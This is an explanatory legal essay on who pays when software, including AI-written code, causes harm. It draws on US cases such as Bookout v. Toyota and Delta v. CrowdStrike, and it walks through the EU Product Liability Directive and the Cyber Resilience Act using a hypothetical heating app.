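The most serious worry is that open-ended liability would drive small makers out of business. An error in one copy of a program is in every copy, so thousands of losses can occur in the same week, which also makes the risk hard to insure. If a cold spell burst pipes in all 300 of the letting company's flats and each cost $20,000 to repair, the total would be $6 million, far more than a firm of six people is likely to have.

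Economists reply that if a firm cannot charge enough to cover the harm its product does, the product probably does more harm than good, and protecting the firm is a hidden subsidy paid by the victims. That seems right for products with steady, predictable losses, but it is less convincing for rare disasters, where a useful product might fail only because no insurer will cover it. Liability far beyond a firm's assets also gives it little extra reason to take care, because a bankrupt firm loses the same amount whether it owes $6 million or $60 million.

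The law could address this worry without protecting makers from nearly every financial claim. Musser would let customers sue for careless development, much as clients sue accountants, but bar suits by most people who have no contract with the maker. This would also protect volunteers who publish free software. Some victims would recover nothing, which Musser accepts as an unavoidable result of any limit that works.

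### When an AI wrote the code

A software licence covers AI-written code in the same way as any other code, and a rent refund is a pure economic loss whether a person or an AI made the error. The letting company therefore still faces the two largest obstacles to recovering its loss from the software maker.

AI agents could slightly change the dispute over whether software is a product or a service. They make it cheap to write a custom program for a single customer, and a custom program looks more like a service than an off-the-shelf one does. If more software is made this way, courts will have to decide the question more often.

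Claims over attacks may become somewhat easier to win. AI models now find security holes by the thousand, so a maker will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attacker finding one. The same tools reduce the burden of looking for holes, which is B in the Hand formula. A firm may also find it hard to blame its own AI agent. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit had ruled that when an AI agent is used to access a computer, a person and not the agent "accesses" it under the federal hacking law, although it can be difficult to work out which person. That law doesn't cover defective products, but a court that reasons this way is unlikely to treat a coding agent as an independent wrongdoer that breaks the chain of causation.

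The biggest change with AI-generated code is in proving carelessness. In an ordinary case, the claimant has to reconstruct what a programmer knew and how closely a reviewer looked. An AI agent's logs and the approval records may show that nobody reviewed the change. The claimant would still have to prove that a careful firm would have had a person read it, and that this person would probably have noticed the problem.

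Better AI review would make both points harder to prove. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If the heating firm had used a good AI reviewer, run thorough tests and released the change gradually, a court might well find that it had taken reasonable care. The neighbour would then have to pay for the damage to her ceiling herself.

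## Cases where US software makers have been made to pay

Most successful claims against American software makers have avoided the licence and the economic loss rule. Some involved an injured person, and others belonged to the government, which did not have to show that the software had failed. Delta Air Lines' pending case is harder because the airline had a contract with the software maker and lost mainly money.

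### Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had mistakenly pumped the accelerator instead of the brake (Koopman, 2014).

The main claim was in strict liability. It didn't matter whether software counts as a product, because the product was a car.

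In his slides for the *Bookout v. Toyota* trial, Michael Barr explained how the car's throttle could stick open. His team had access to Toyota's code in a secure room for about 18 months. The software ran 24 tasks at once, and one of them, "Task X", turned the driver's use of the pedal into a throttle setting. A memory error could stop Task X while the others kept running. Another task might then hold the throttle at the last setting it had received. All five emergency modes ran inside Task X, so they stopped with it. In one test, a car set to cruise at 68 miles per hour accelerated past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

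Restarting the car erased the evidence, so Barr could not say for certain which error had caused the crash. He argued by elimination instead. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and there was testimony that the driver was alert and braking. He concluded that a software failure was more likely than the other explanations, which is all a civil claim normally requires.

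Barr also described a precaution Toyota could have taken. A second chip monitored the main computer and could have reset it whenever the driver braked and the throttle stayed open. The chip had enough spare memory, so he estimated the extra cost per car at zero. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time, but with that cost spread over hundreds of thousands of cars, the burden B in the Hand formula would still be tiny.

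Much of the evidence was about how Toyota checked its code. Barr listed "inadequate and untracked peer code reviews" and the lack of a bug-tracking system. Toyota could not have reviewed the monitor chip's source code, because it had never received the code from its supplier. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, testified that Toyota's reviews were informal and covered only parts of the program. He also showed the jury a Toyota document that marked several kinds of software inspection with an X, meaning "no knowledge at Toyota".

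Koopman used Toyota's research to estimate how many bugs remained. A Toyota engineer had found, in a paper, about one major bug for every 30 violations of an industry coding standard. Barr had counted 81,514 violations, which implied 2,717 major bugs. Koopman conceded that this was not an exact count but said the number was not as low as ten.

Toyota relied heavily on test driving, and Koopman explained why that could not find rare faults. He estimated that the company had tested for about a million hours, while the Camrys built in one year would be driven about 145 million hours annually. A fault that occurs once every 20 million hours would have about a 5% chance of appearing in Toyota's tests, but drivers of those Camrys would encounter it about seven times a year.

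The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims shows that jurors rejected her claim of deceit and found no intentional malice. But they found "reckless disregard" of her rights, which allowed them to consider adding punitive damages. Toyota reached a confidential settlement the next day, before jurors could decide on an amount, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013).

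The verdict does not prove that Barr was right about the crash. He and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs, and Koopman had not seen the source code himself. NASA had studied the throttle system earlier and found no electronic cause for such accidents. Barr replied that NASA had worked from wrong information, including Toyota's figure of 41% for how much of one critical area of memory was in use. He measured 94%. Because the case settled, no higher court examined the evidence.

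### What review records can prove

Toyota's review practices probably helped the plaintiffs in two ways, although in theory they were irrelevant to the strict liability claim, since even a perfectly careful maker has to pay for a defect. Jurors who have heard that nobody properly checked the code will more readily believe that it contained the error, even if no expert can point to it. Poor records also support a finding of recklessness, which can add punitive damages to the cost of the harm. Good records therefore help a maker more than the simple model of strict liability suggests.

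Koopman held that "if it is not written down, it did not happen," but he did not demand the same effort for every product. He said safety standards rank software by the harm it could do, so a product that could at worst cause a paper cut needs less care than one that could kill. Engineers could also break a coding rule if they wrote down why it was safe. By the same reasoning, the heating firm could defend a written policy that lets changes to the colour scheme through without human review, but it would struggle to defend an unexplained gap in the records for the boiler logic.

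A written policy also creates a risk if the firm doesn't follow it. Barr found that Toyota's code violated at least 32% of the company's own coding rules, and presented this as evidence of poor discipline. If the heating firm's handbook said that an engineer reads every change, its October approval records would show that nobody had read the sensor change. A lawyer might advise the firm to promise less in the handbook, which would protect the firm but wouldn't make the flats any safer.

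AI review would also leave a record, and jurors might give it weight. But Koopman criticised Toyota for running its safety checks on the same processor that did the calculations, because a processor that had made a mistake could not be trusted to catch it. "Nobody can check their own stuff," he said, comparing it to proofreading. An expert could make the same objection if one model both wrote and reviewed a change. A firm could answer that objection better if it used a different model for review and kept the results of tests that the first model could not alter.

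### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that the airline put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limited CrowdStrike's liability and excluded consequential loss, so Delta might have recovered very little on an ordinary claim. Delta Air Lines (2024) listed nine counts in its complaint, including breach of contract, strict product liability and gross negligence. In Georgia, gross negligence roughly means failing to take even slight care. Courts often refuse to let a contract protect a firm from its own gross negligence, so the claim is valuable to a customer whose contract limits what it can recover.

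According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to continue, pointing to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The product liability claim was dismissed.

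This is a modest victory so far. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia court can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain that the claim could not succeed. It also reports that the contract may still cap damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would recover "single-digit millions of dollars" at most, which would be less than 2% of the airline's net loss.

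Delta may also struggle to show that CrowdStrike took no care at all. The company had run an automated checker on the update, but a bug in the checker let the faulty file pass. Delta can reply that no sensible firm would send a file to millions of computers after only one automated check. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's old computer systems for its slow recovery, and say Delta refused their help.

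The parties in the case were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report in June 2026. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. CrowdStrike (2025) explains that a federal law on airlines overrides state claims related to airline services, even when the defendant isn't an airline. Some customers have received settlement offers, but CrowdStrike describes the total as immaterial and expects its insurance to cover all of it.

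Victims' own insurers have paid for some of the damage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid United for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and that United is suing an eighth, Homesite, over a $5 million share.

The outage still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note from its accounts, records related expenses of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after insurance. The quarterly report adds $18.1 million. The total is about 2% of the estimated $10 billion in worldwide losses, and part of it went to lawyers rather than victims.

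Bearing even 2% of the losses should have been enough to make basic precautions worthwhile. If releasing updates in stages had cost CrowdStrike $1 million a year, it would have paid for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such an outage by just over half a percentage point. The company may have thought the chance was smaller than that, or nobody may have made the calculation. Bearing a higher share of the losses would not necessarily have corrected a bad estimate of the risk.

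Liability for gross negligence mainly encourages firms to run cheap automatic checks on AI-written code. A firm that runs tests, uses a good AI reviewer and releases changes gradually has probably taken at least slight care, even if no person reads the code. The risk of liability is much greater for a firm that lets agents send untested changes to every customer at once.

### False statements to the government

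In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a lawsuit over the security of the software in DNA-sequencing machines it had sold to US government agencies. The lawsuit relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that, between 2016 and 2023, Illumina sold machines with vulnerabilities, gave its product security staff too few resources, and falsely stated that the software met recognised security standards. The announcement does not mention any attack on the machines. Illumina denied the allegations and, according to SC Media, settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty. No court decided whether it was liable. Konnath (2025), in *Illumina To Pay $9.8M To Resolve Cybersecurity Qui Tam Case*, calls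 the lawsuit the first of its kind.

A former Illumina manager, Erica Lenore, started the case. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and she received $1.9 million, or about 19%. Such suits help because an employee often knows who reviewed which changes, while an outsider like the neighbour downstairs does not. They may help less as agents take over the work, because a firm of six people has few potential whistleblowers, although its agents' logs may contain the same information.

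The False Claims Act penalizes false statements, whether or not a defect causes damage. If the heating firm sold its app to a federal housing agency and said that an engineer reviewed every change, knowing this was untrue, it could owe money even if a warm winter kept a defect from doing harm. If the firm had accurately described its process as AI review, the agency could have refused to buy the app but would have little basis for a claim under the act. The act therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to disclose that they skip review than to do the review.

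### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, so it often settles for an order that controls how the company works for years. A company that breaks the order can face large penalties.

One FTC order deals directly with code review. The commission had accused D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras, of leaving well-known security flaws in its products. In a 2019 settlement, D-Link agreed to review the code of every release with automated scanning tools before shipping it, and to test each release for vulnerabilities. An outside assessor had to check this programme every two years. D-Link paid no money, and the order did not require a person to read the code.

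An FTC settlement announced in December 2025 is closer to the problem of unread code. It was with Illusory Systems, whose Nomad service moved cryptocurrency between networks. The commission alleged that the company released inadequately tested code in June 2022, and that hackers used the resulting flaw to steal about $186 million a few weeks later. The settlement required the company to run a security programme and return recovered money to users. Because those users had lost only money, the economic loss rule would have made it difficult for them to sue for negligence, but the rule does not apply to the FTC.

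The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, had less success against SolarWinds. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's network management software in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In 2023, the SEC accused SolarWinds and its head of security of misleading investors about the company's cybersecurity. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false, but rejected its argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

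SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing, though it had earlier agreed to pay shareholders $26 million to settle a private lawsuit. The lawsuit alleged that the company had misled shareholders about its security, not that its software had harmed them. Many customers had to pay for their own investigations and repairs.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Bookout could rely on strict liability because a car is plainly a product. A 2025 decision suggests that the homeowner with the ruined floor may be able to rely on it for an app too.

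Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages.

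The distinction resembles the Ninth Circuit's contrast between a compass and a book about using one. It also follows the approach a federal judge in California took in 2023 in a large group of lawsuits against social media companies. She asked whether each disputed feature was more like a physical object or an idea, and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product.

A claim over the heating app would probably do well under either approach, because a rule for switching a boiler on and off contains no opinion. But the Garcia ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the Character.AI app was defective.

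### Which claims could reach the heating firm

The table shows what each route covers and what it has paid out. The last column assumes that the heating firm shipped the sensor change after automated tests and AI review, without a person reading it.

| Route | Harm covered | Fault required | Payment so far | Could it reach the heating firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Injury and damage to other property | None, but the product must be defective | $3 million in *Bookout*, plus a confidential settlement | Yes, if the court treats the app as a product |
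| Gross negligence | Possibly business losses, despite the contract | Almost no care | No judgment yet for Delta | Probably not |
| False Claims Act | Government money | A knowingly false claim | $9.8 million from Illumina | Only if it misled a federal buyer |
| FTC action | Harm to consumers | An unfair or deceptive practice | Nothing from D-Link; recovered money returned in the Nomad case | Possibly, though most such cases concern security |
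| SEC action | Harm to investors | A misleading statement | Nothing from SolarWinds | No, unless it misleads investors |

None of these routes clearly requires a person to read the code. Strict liability comes closest to making human review worthwhile, because the firm pays for any defect its other checks miss. The remaining routes mostly reward a firm for taking basic precautions and describing them truthfully. The letting company is still unlikely to recover its rent refunds, because the firm's tests and AI review would make gross negligence hard to prove.

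The neighbour has the strongest claim, but proving it could cost more than she would recover for her ceiling and wrist. Barr's team needed months with Toyota's code, and Toyota had opposed giving Koopman access to it. An AI model could now search the heating app's much smaller program quickly, which should make an expert's work cheaper. She would still need a court order to get the code and its logs from the firm. She would have a better chance if other people whose homes flooded that week joined her, because they could share the cost of one expert.

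## The EU Product Liability Directive and software

A 1985 European directive introduced strict liability for defective products, which it defined as movable things. Lawyers disagreed about whether a downloaded program fit that definition, much as American lawyers have disagreed about whether an app is a product.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces those rules. The text that went to signature, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), begins with 64 recitals, which are explanations that guide courts but are not rules themselves. One recital gives uncertainty about the meaning of "product" as a reason for the reform. The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, so there are no judgments under them yet.

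### Software as a product

Article 4 lists software among products. According to the recitals, software is a product whether customers store it on a device, reach it over a network or subscribe to it as a service. In the EU, the heating firm therefore can't argue, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that its app is a service.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it excludes the content of an e-book and "the mere source code of software". The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line. The directive does not cover an electronic mushroom guide, but it probably covers an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs.

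The directive doesn't define software. The German government says in its implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that this leaves room for new technology. In its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the internet industry association eco objects to the lack of a definition.

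The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else design or make it, or markets it under their own name. The heating firm is the manufacturer of its app even though AI agents wrote nearly all of the code. The definition also covers people who develop a product for their own use. If the letting company had an AI agent write a boiler controller for its 300 flats, it would probably become a manufacturer and be liable to any tenant the controller injured. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

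The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a library for reading sensor data are not liable under the directive, but a heating firm that builds the library into its app is liable for defects in the library as well as in its own code. If the firm uses coding agents, this liability can extend to outside libraries that an agent added and nobody at the firm has looked at. Software supplied in exchange for personal data counts as commercial even if it is free of charge, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

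### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. But an insurer that has paid for a homeowner's ruined floor can take over her claim, and a consumer group can sue on behalf of many people at once where the law allows it.

Article 6 of the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work. Finally, it covers the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work.

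Suppose an agent at the heating firm writes a clean-up routine to delete old sensor readings from the tablets that run the app. A mistake in a folder name makes the routine delete everything else in the folder too. Nobody reads the change, and the app installs it overnight. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Claimant | What the bug does | Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
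| A man recovering from surgery | Deletes his heating schedule, so the boiler stays off and he gets hypothermia | €9,000 in medical costs and lost pay | Yes |
| A family | Erases their photos | €600 to recover the files | Yes |
| A company that owns a shop | Erases the price list its tills use, so the shop closes for a day | €4,000 in lost sales | No |

The man's case is simple because the directive covers all material losses that follow from an injury. He can also claim for pain and suffering if national law compensates it.

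The family can recover the cost of restoring their photos. If they had a free backup, they have probably lost no money. If the photos are gone for good, any payment for their sentimental value depends on national law. The family would get nothing for the photos under the directive if one of them were a photographer who also used the files for work. The directive would still cover the tablet itself, as property, if the photographer used it for both work and leisure. The legislators set a stricter rule for data because they feared an excessive number of lawsuits.

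The shop's claim fails because its owner is a company, the price list is professional data, and lost sales alone are pure economic loss. A sole trader, as a natural person, would still face the last two obstacles. Either could sue under the contract or under national fault law. The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal since withdrawn, would have adapted national fault law for AI.

If both eligible claimants recover in full, the firm pays €9,600 of the €13,600 in harm, or 71%. If there were ten such shops for each injured man and each family, it would pay only 19%. The directive therefore puts much more pressure on makers of consumer apps than on makers of business software.

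The neighbour downstairs can claim for her ceiling and her wrist without needing a contract with the firm, and the homeowner can claim for her floor and furniture. But the letting company can't use the directive, even for its burst pipes. American tort law is more favourable to the company on this point, at least if its licence doesn't bar the claim.

Injured people also no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a bug ruined a €400 rug in each of 10,000 homes, the software's maker could now owe €4 million, whereas it would have owed nothing under the old rules. Few people would go to court alone over a rug, but Freshfields, a law firm that wrote the EU chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), expects the change to make it more worthwhile to bring small claims together.

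### When software is defective

The directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large. Usefulness is not part of the test, so an app that miscalculates a heating bill may work badly without being defective in this sense.

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and several of those it lists fit the heating app, including foreseeable use, the effect of other products that connect to it, and any ability to keep learning. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, which could apply to a frost protection mode. Under the recitals, a product may also be defective if it relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when the connection drops. A dead sensor poses much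 the same problem. A line in the manual telling users to check their batteries would probably not protect the firm from liability, because warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe.

The directive's factors for judging whether a product is defective do not include how carefully the maker worked, so evidence about who read the sensor change would not settle whether the app was defective.

A court normally judges a product such as a kettle as it was on the day it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that day, the court judges it as it was when it left that control. A software maker keeps control for as long as it supplies updates, allows someone else to supply them, or is able to do either. A customer who bought a safe heating app in 2027 can therefore claim for a defect introduced by an update in 2029.

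A maker that still controls its product is also liable for harm caused by a lack of updates needed for safety. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the app's login system, the heating firm does nothing, and a stranger uses the flaw to switch off boilers in January. The firm is liable for the resulting injuries, and the stranger's role doesn't reduce what the firm owes. American claimants find it much harder to win when a criminal's act comes between the error and the harm. According to the recitals, the directive creates no duty to provide updates, so the firm may stop supporting the app. But stopping doesn't seem to end the firm's control if it can still send updates. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if a customer carelessly fails to install an available fix.

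Under the directive, a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so a firm can release a fix without it counting as an admission.

### What a court can order the maker to disclose

The firm holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The neighbour might offer a plumber's report and a screenshot of the app showing 19 °C in a frozen flat.

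Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the firm to present complicated material in an understandable form. The firm may have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already has, which could be useful when an agent's log runs to thousands of pages.

Freshfields, writing in Chambers, expects that courts could order disclosure of design documents, source code, training data and test reports. Neither that list nor the directive mentions prompts, agent logs or records of code review, so it is unclear how much of this material courts will order disclosed.

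Prompts seem the easiest records to obtain. The instruction to stop the boiler from misbehaving when the radio link drops out is like a design document, because it records what the firm wanted the app to do. An agent's log could show which change introduced the fault and whether any test included a dead sensor. A request for review records is harder to justify. Since care is no defence, the firm can argue that who read the change is irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if the firm also claims that nobody could have discovered the defect, because what its reviewers noticed is then important evidence.

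Some of the logs may belong to the AI provider. The duty to disclose applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A firm that can download its logs from the provider probably has them at its disposal, but it may not if the provider deleted them after a month. Article 9 does not require firms to keep records, so a firm might be tempted to delete its logs early, though it could then struggle to defend itself when a court presumes that its product was defective.

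The German government expects each disclosure request to cost a company about €26. Its bill assumes about 10,000 product liability cases a year, with disclosure requested in 1,000 of them, and allows 40 minutes of company time per request at €38.60 an hour. The €26 figure seems far too low for software disputes, given that the experts in *Bookout* had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months. *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), raised concerns about the procedural fairness of the disclosure rules.

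### Proof and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases this burden with three kinds of presumption, which the defendant can rebut.

A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The safety rules could include those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A heating app that erases family photos seems about as clear. The frozen flats are less certain, because a boiler can stop for many reasons, and someone would first have to trace the failure to the app.

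The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Once the neighbour has proved that the app leaves boilers off in freezing weather, she shouldn't need an expert to prove that this caused a pipe to burst.

If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. This can decide a case, because national courts often demand a high degree of probability. A claimant like Jean Bookout, whose expert could not identify the exact error behind the crash, would clearly benefit.

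Freshfields considers AI systems prime candidates for this last presumption, since it is hard to explain how they reach a decision. The AI-written code in the heating app, however, is ordinary code that an expert can read, and the faulty sensor change may be only a few lines long. A court could reasonably find such a case no more complex than if a person had written those lines. The presumption is more likely to help a claimant if the agents have made thousands of changes and nobody at the firm can explain how the parts work together. The firm would also struggle to rebut the presumption if it didn't understand its own product.

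### Defences, and what they leave for code review

The defences in Article 11 do not include having taken care. If the heating firm's engineer had read the sensor change and missed the problem, the firm would owe the neighbour as much as if nobody had read it. Following a recognised review standard is not a defence either. Complying with legal requirements is a defence only if it caused the defect.

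A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence helps a kettle maker whose customer damaged the kettle. But Article 11 withdraws it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, so it offers little protection to the maker of an app that updates itself.

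Code review therefore benefits the firm only if it prevents harm or supplies useful evidence. The directive affects s, the share of harm the firm bears, in several ways. If the directive covers 71% of the harm, half of the people entitled to compensation claim it, and 80% of those claims succeed, the firm pays for about 28% of the harm (0.71 × 0.5 × 0.8). The 50% and 80% figures are guesses. Under the thresholds in the worked example, a firm that bears 28% of the harm would run AI review on everything and have a person read only the most dangerous changes, such as those to the boiler's safety cut-out.

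### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development risk defence does depend on what review can find. A maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals set the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the maker knew. The wording does not mention the cost of finding the defect, which is central to the Hand formula.

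The defence wouldn't help the heating firm with the frozen sensor reading. Batteries are known to die, and one test with a dead sensor would have revealed the problem. The same is true of most ordinary programming errors, so the defence was probably narrow for software even before AI review. It fits a type of flaw that nobody had yet imagined, such as the first known vulnerability to a new kind of processor attack.

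It is unclear whether AI review removes what is left of the defence. A claimant could run an AI reviewer on the old code, show that it finds the flaw, and argue that the flaw could have been found all along. AI models already find many flaws, so claimants will often be able to make this argument.

The maker would have some good replies. The test proves little if the model was released after the relevant date, or if the claimant's instructions directed it to the few lines that contained the flaw. A model that an AI company keeps for its own use may not count as accessible. If the reviewer reports one real flaw among hundreds of false alarms, it is debatable whether it has discovered that flaw.

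AI reviewers also give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw in 3% of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of fifty runs finds it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. If a court asks whether someone could have found the flaw by trying often enough, the defence will almost never be available for software. If it asks whether a single review with the best available tools would probably have found the flaw, a firm that ran such a review might keep the defence. The reference to the most advanced accessible knowledge seems to favour claimants, but it doesn't specify how many attempts a court should assume.

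The date matters because AI reviewers improve quickly. The directive refers to both the time the product went on the market and the period in which the manufacturer controlled it. If the manufacturer kept control after the sale, the German bill uses the moment that control ended. Suppose the heating firm ships a flaw in 2027 that no reviewer can find at the time, a model released in 2028 can find it, and the app injures someone in 2029. If the firm could still send updates, the defence would probably fail.

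A cautious firm would therefore run each new generation of AI reviewer over its whole product, including code that passed review years ago. This would cost far less than having engineers reread everything each year, so on this point the directive gives firms a reason to automate review. A clean report from the best available reviewer would be some evidence that nobody could have found the flaw, but an unread report that flagged it would defeat the defence.

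Member states may remove the defence for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate, and they may keep older national rules that exclude it. Germany's bill keeps the defence for software.

### Contract terms

The licence that defeated Mortenson's claim against Timberline would not defeat a claim under the directive. Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law can't cap the amount either. The man with hypothermia can claim his full €9,000 even if he tapped "I agree" on terms that limited the firm's liability to the price of the app.

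The shop gets no such protection, because the directive doesn't cover its loss. National contract law determines whether the licence can exclude liability for the lost sales. The heating firm will presumably keep its disclaimers, since they still work against some business customers and may discourage consumers from suing if they don't know the terms have no effect on their claims.

### The start date and national laws

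As published in 2024, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continued only for those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, this wording left products placed on the market on 9 December under neither set of rules. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) treated this as an obvious error in every language version and changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026. Older guides, such as the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products* (2024), give the uncorrected date.

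The start date is harder to apply to software that changes every week. A maker places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. An app already on sale in November 2026 therefore seems to stay under the old rules, with their uncertainty about software, until an update amounts to a substantial modification and makes it a new product. If product safety law sets no threshold, an update is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or increases the risk.

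The sensor change created a new hazard, but a court might find that the app's performance and purpose stayed the same. Agents tend to deliver many small changes, each of which may be insubstantial on its own. The directive doesn't settle whether a court should add them together, or whether each customer's download is a separate product with its own date.

The right to compensation under the directive normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and ordinary updates don't restart the period. On a literal reading, if an app was first sold in January 2027 and an update injured somebody in February 2037, a week after its release, that person would have no claim.

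Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a state does so, an injured person there normally can't rely on the directive against a private firm. States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it.

Germany's new product liability law is the first full revision of its rules since 1989. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, scheduled the vote for 8 October 2026, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December, but that courts will still have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

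Austria is late in transposing the directive. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. If an app first sold after the deadline causes a pipe to burst in Vienna this winter, the homeowner may have to sue under the old Austrian law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive, as far as its wording allows.

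## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the duty to test

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation, so it binds manufacturers in every member state without a national law, and Austria's delay does not affect it. The Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale. A national authority can fine a manufacturer that ignores them even if nobody has suffered a loss. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026.

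The Act concerns cybersecurity and defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The sensor change, which lets a flat freeze when a battery dies, is probably a vulnerability as well as an ordinary error. Somebody could jam the sensor's radio on a mild afternoon, and the app would keep using the afternoon's temperature while the flat froze overnight. An error that no attacker could use, such as a misspelt label, falls outside the Act.

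### Apps and cloud services

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. This includes apps that customers install on their phones. Medical devices, cars and some other products are exempt, mostly because they have their own rules.

A product also includes any remote data processing that the manufacturer designed, or had someone design, and that the product needs for one of its functions. If the heating firm runs a server that passes commands from the phone to the boiler, the server has to meet the same requirements as the app.

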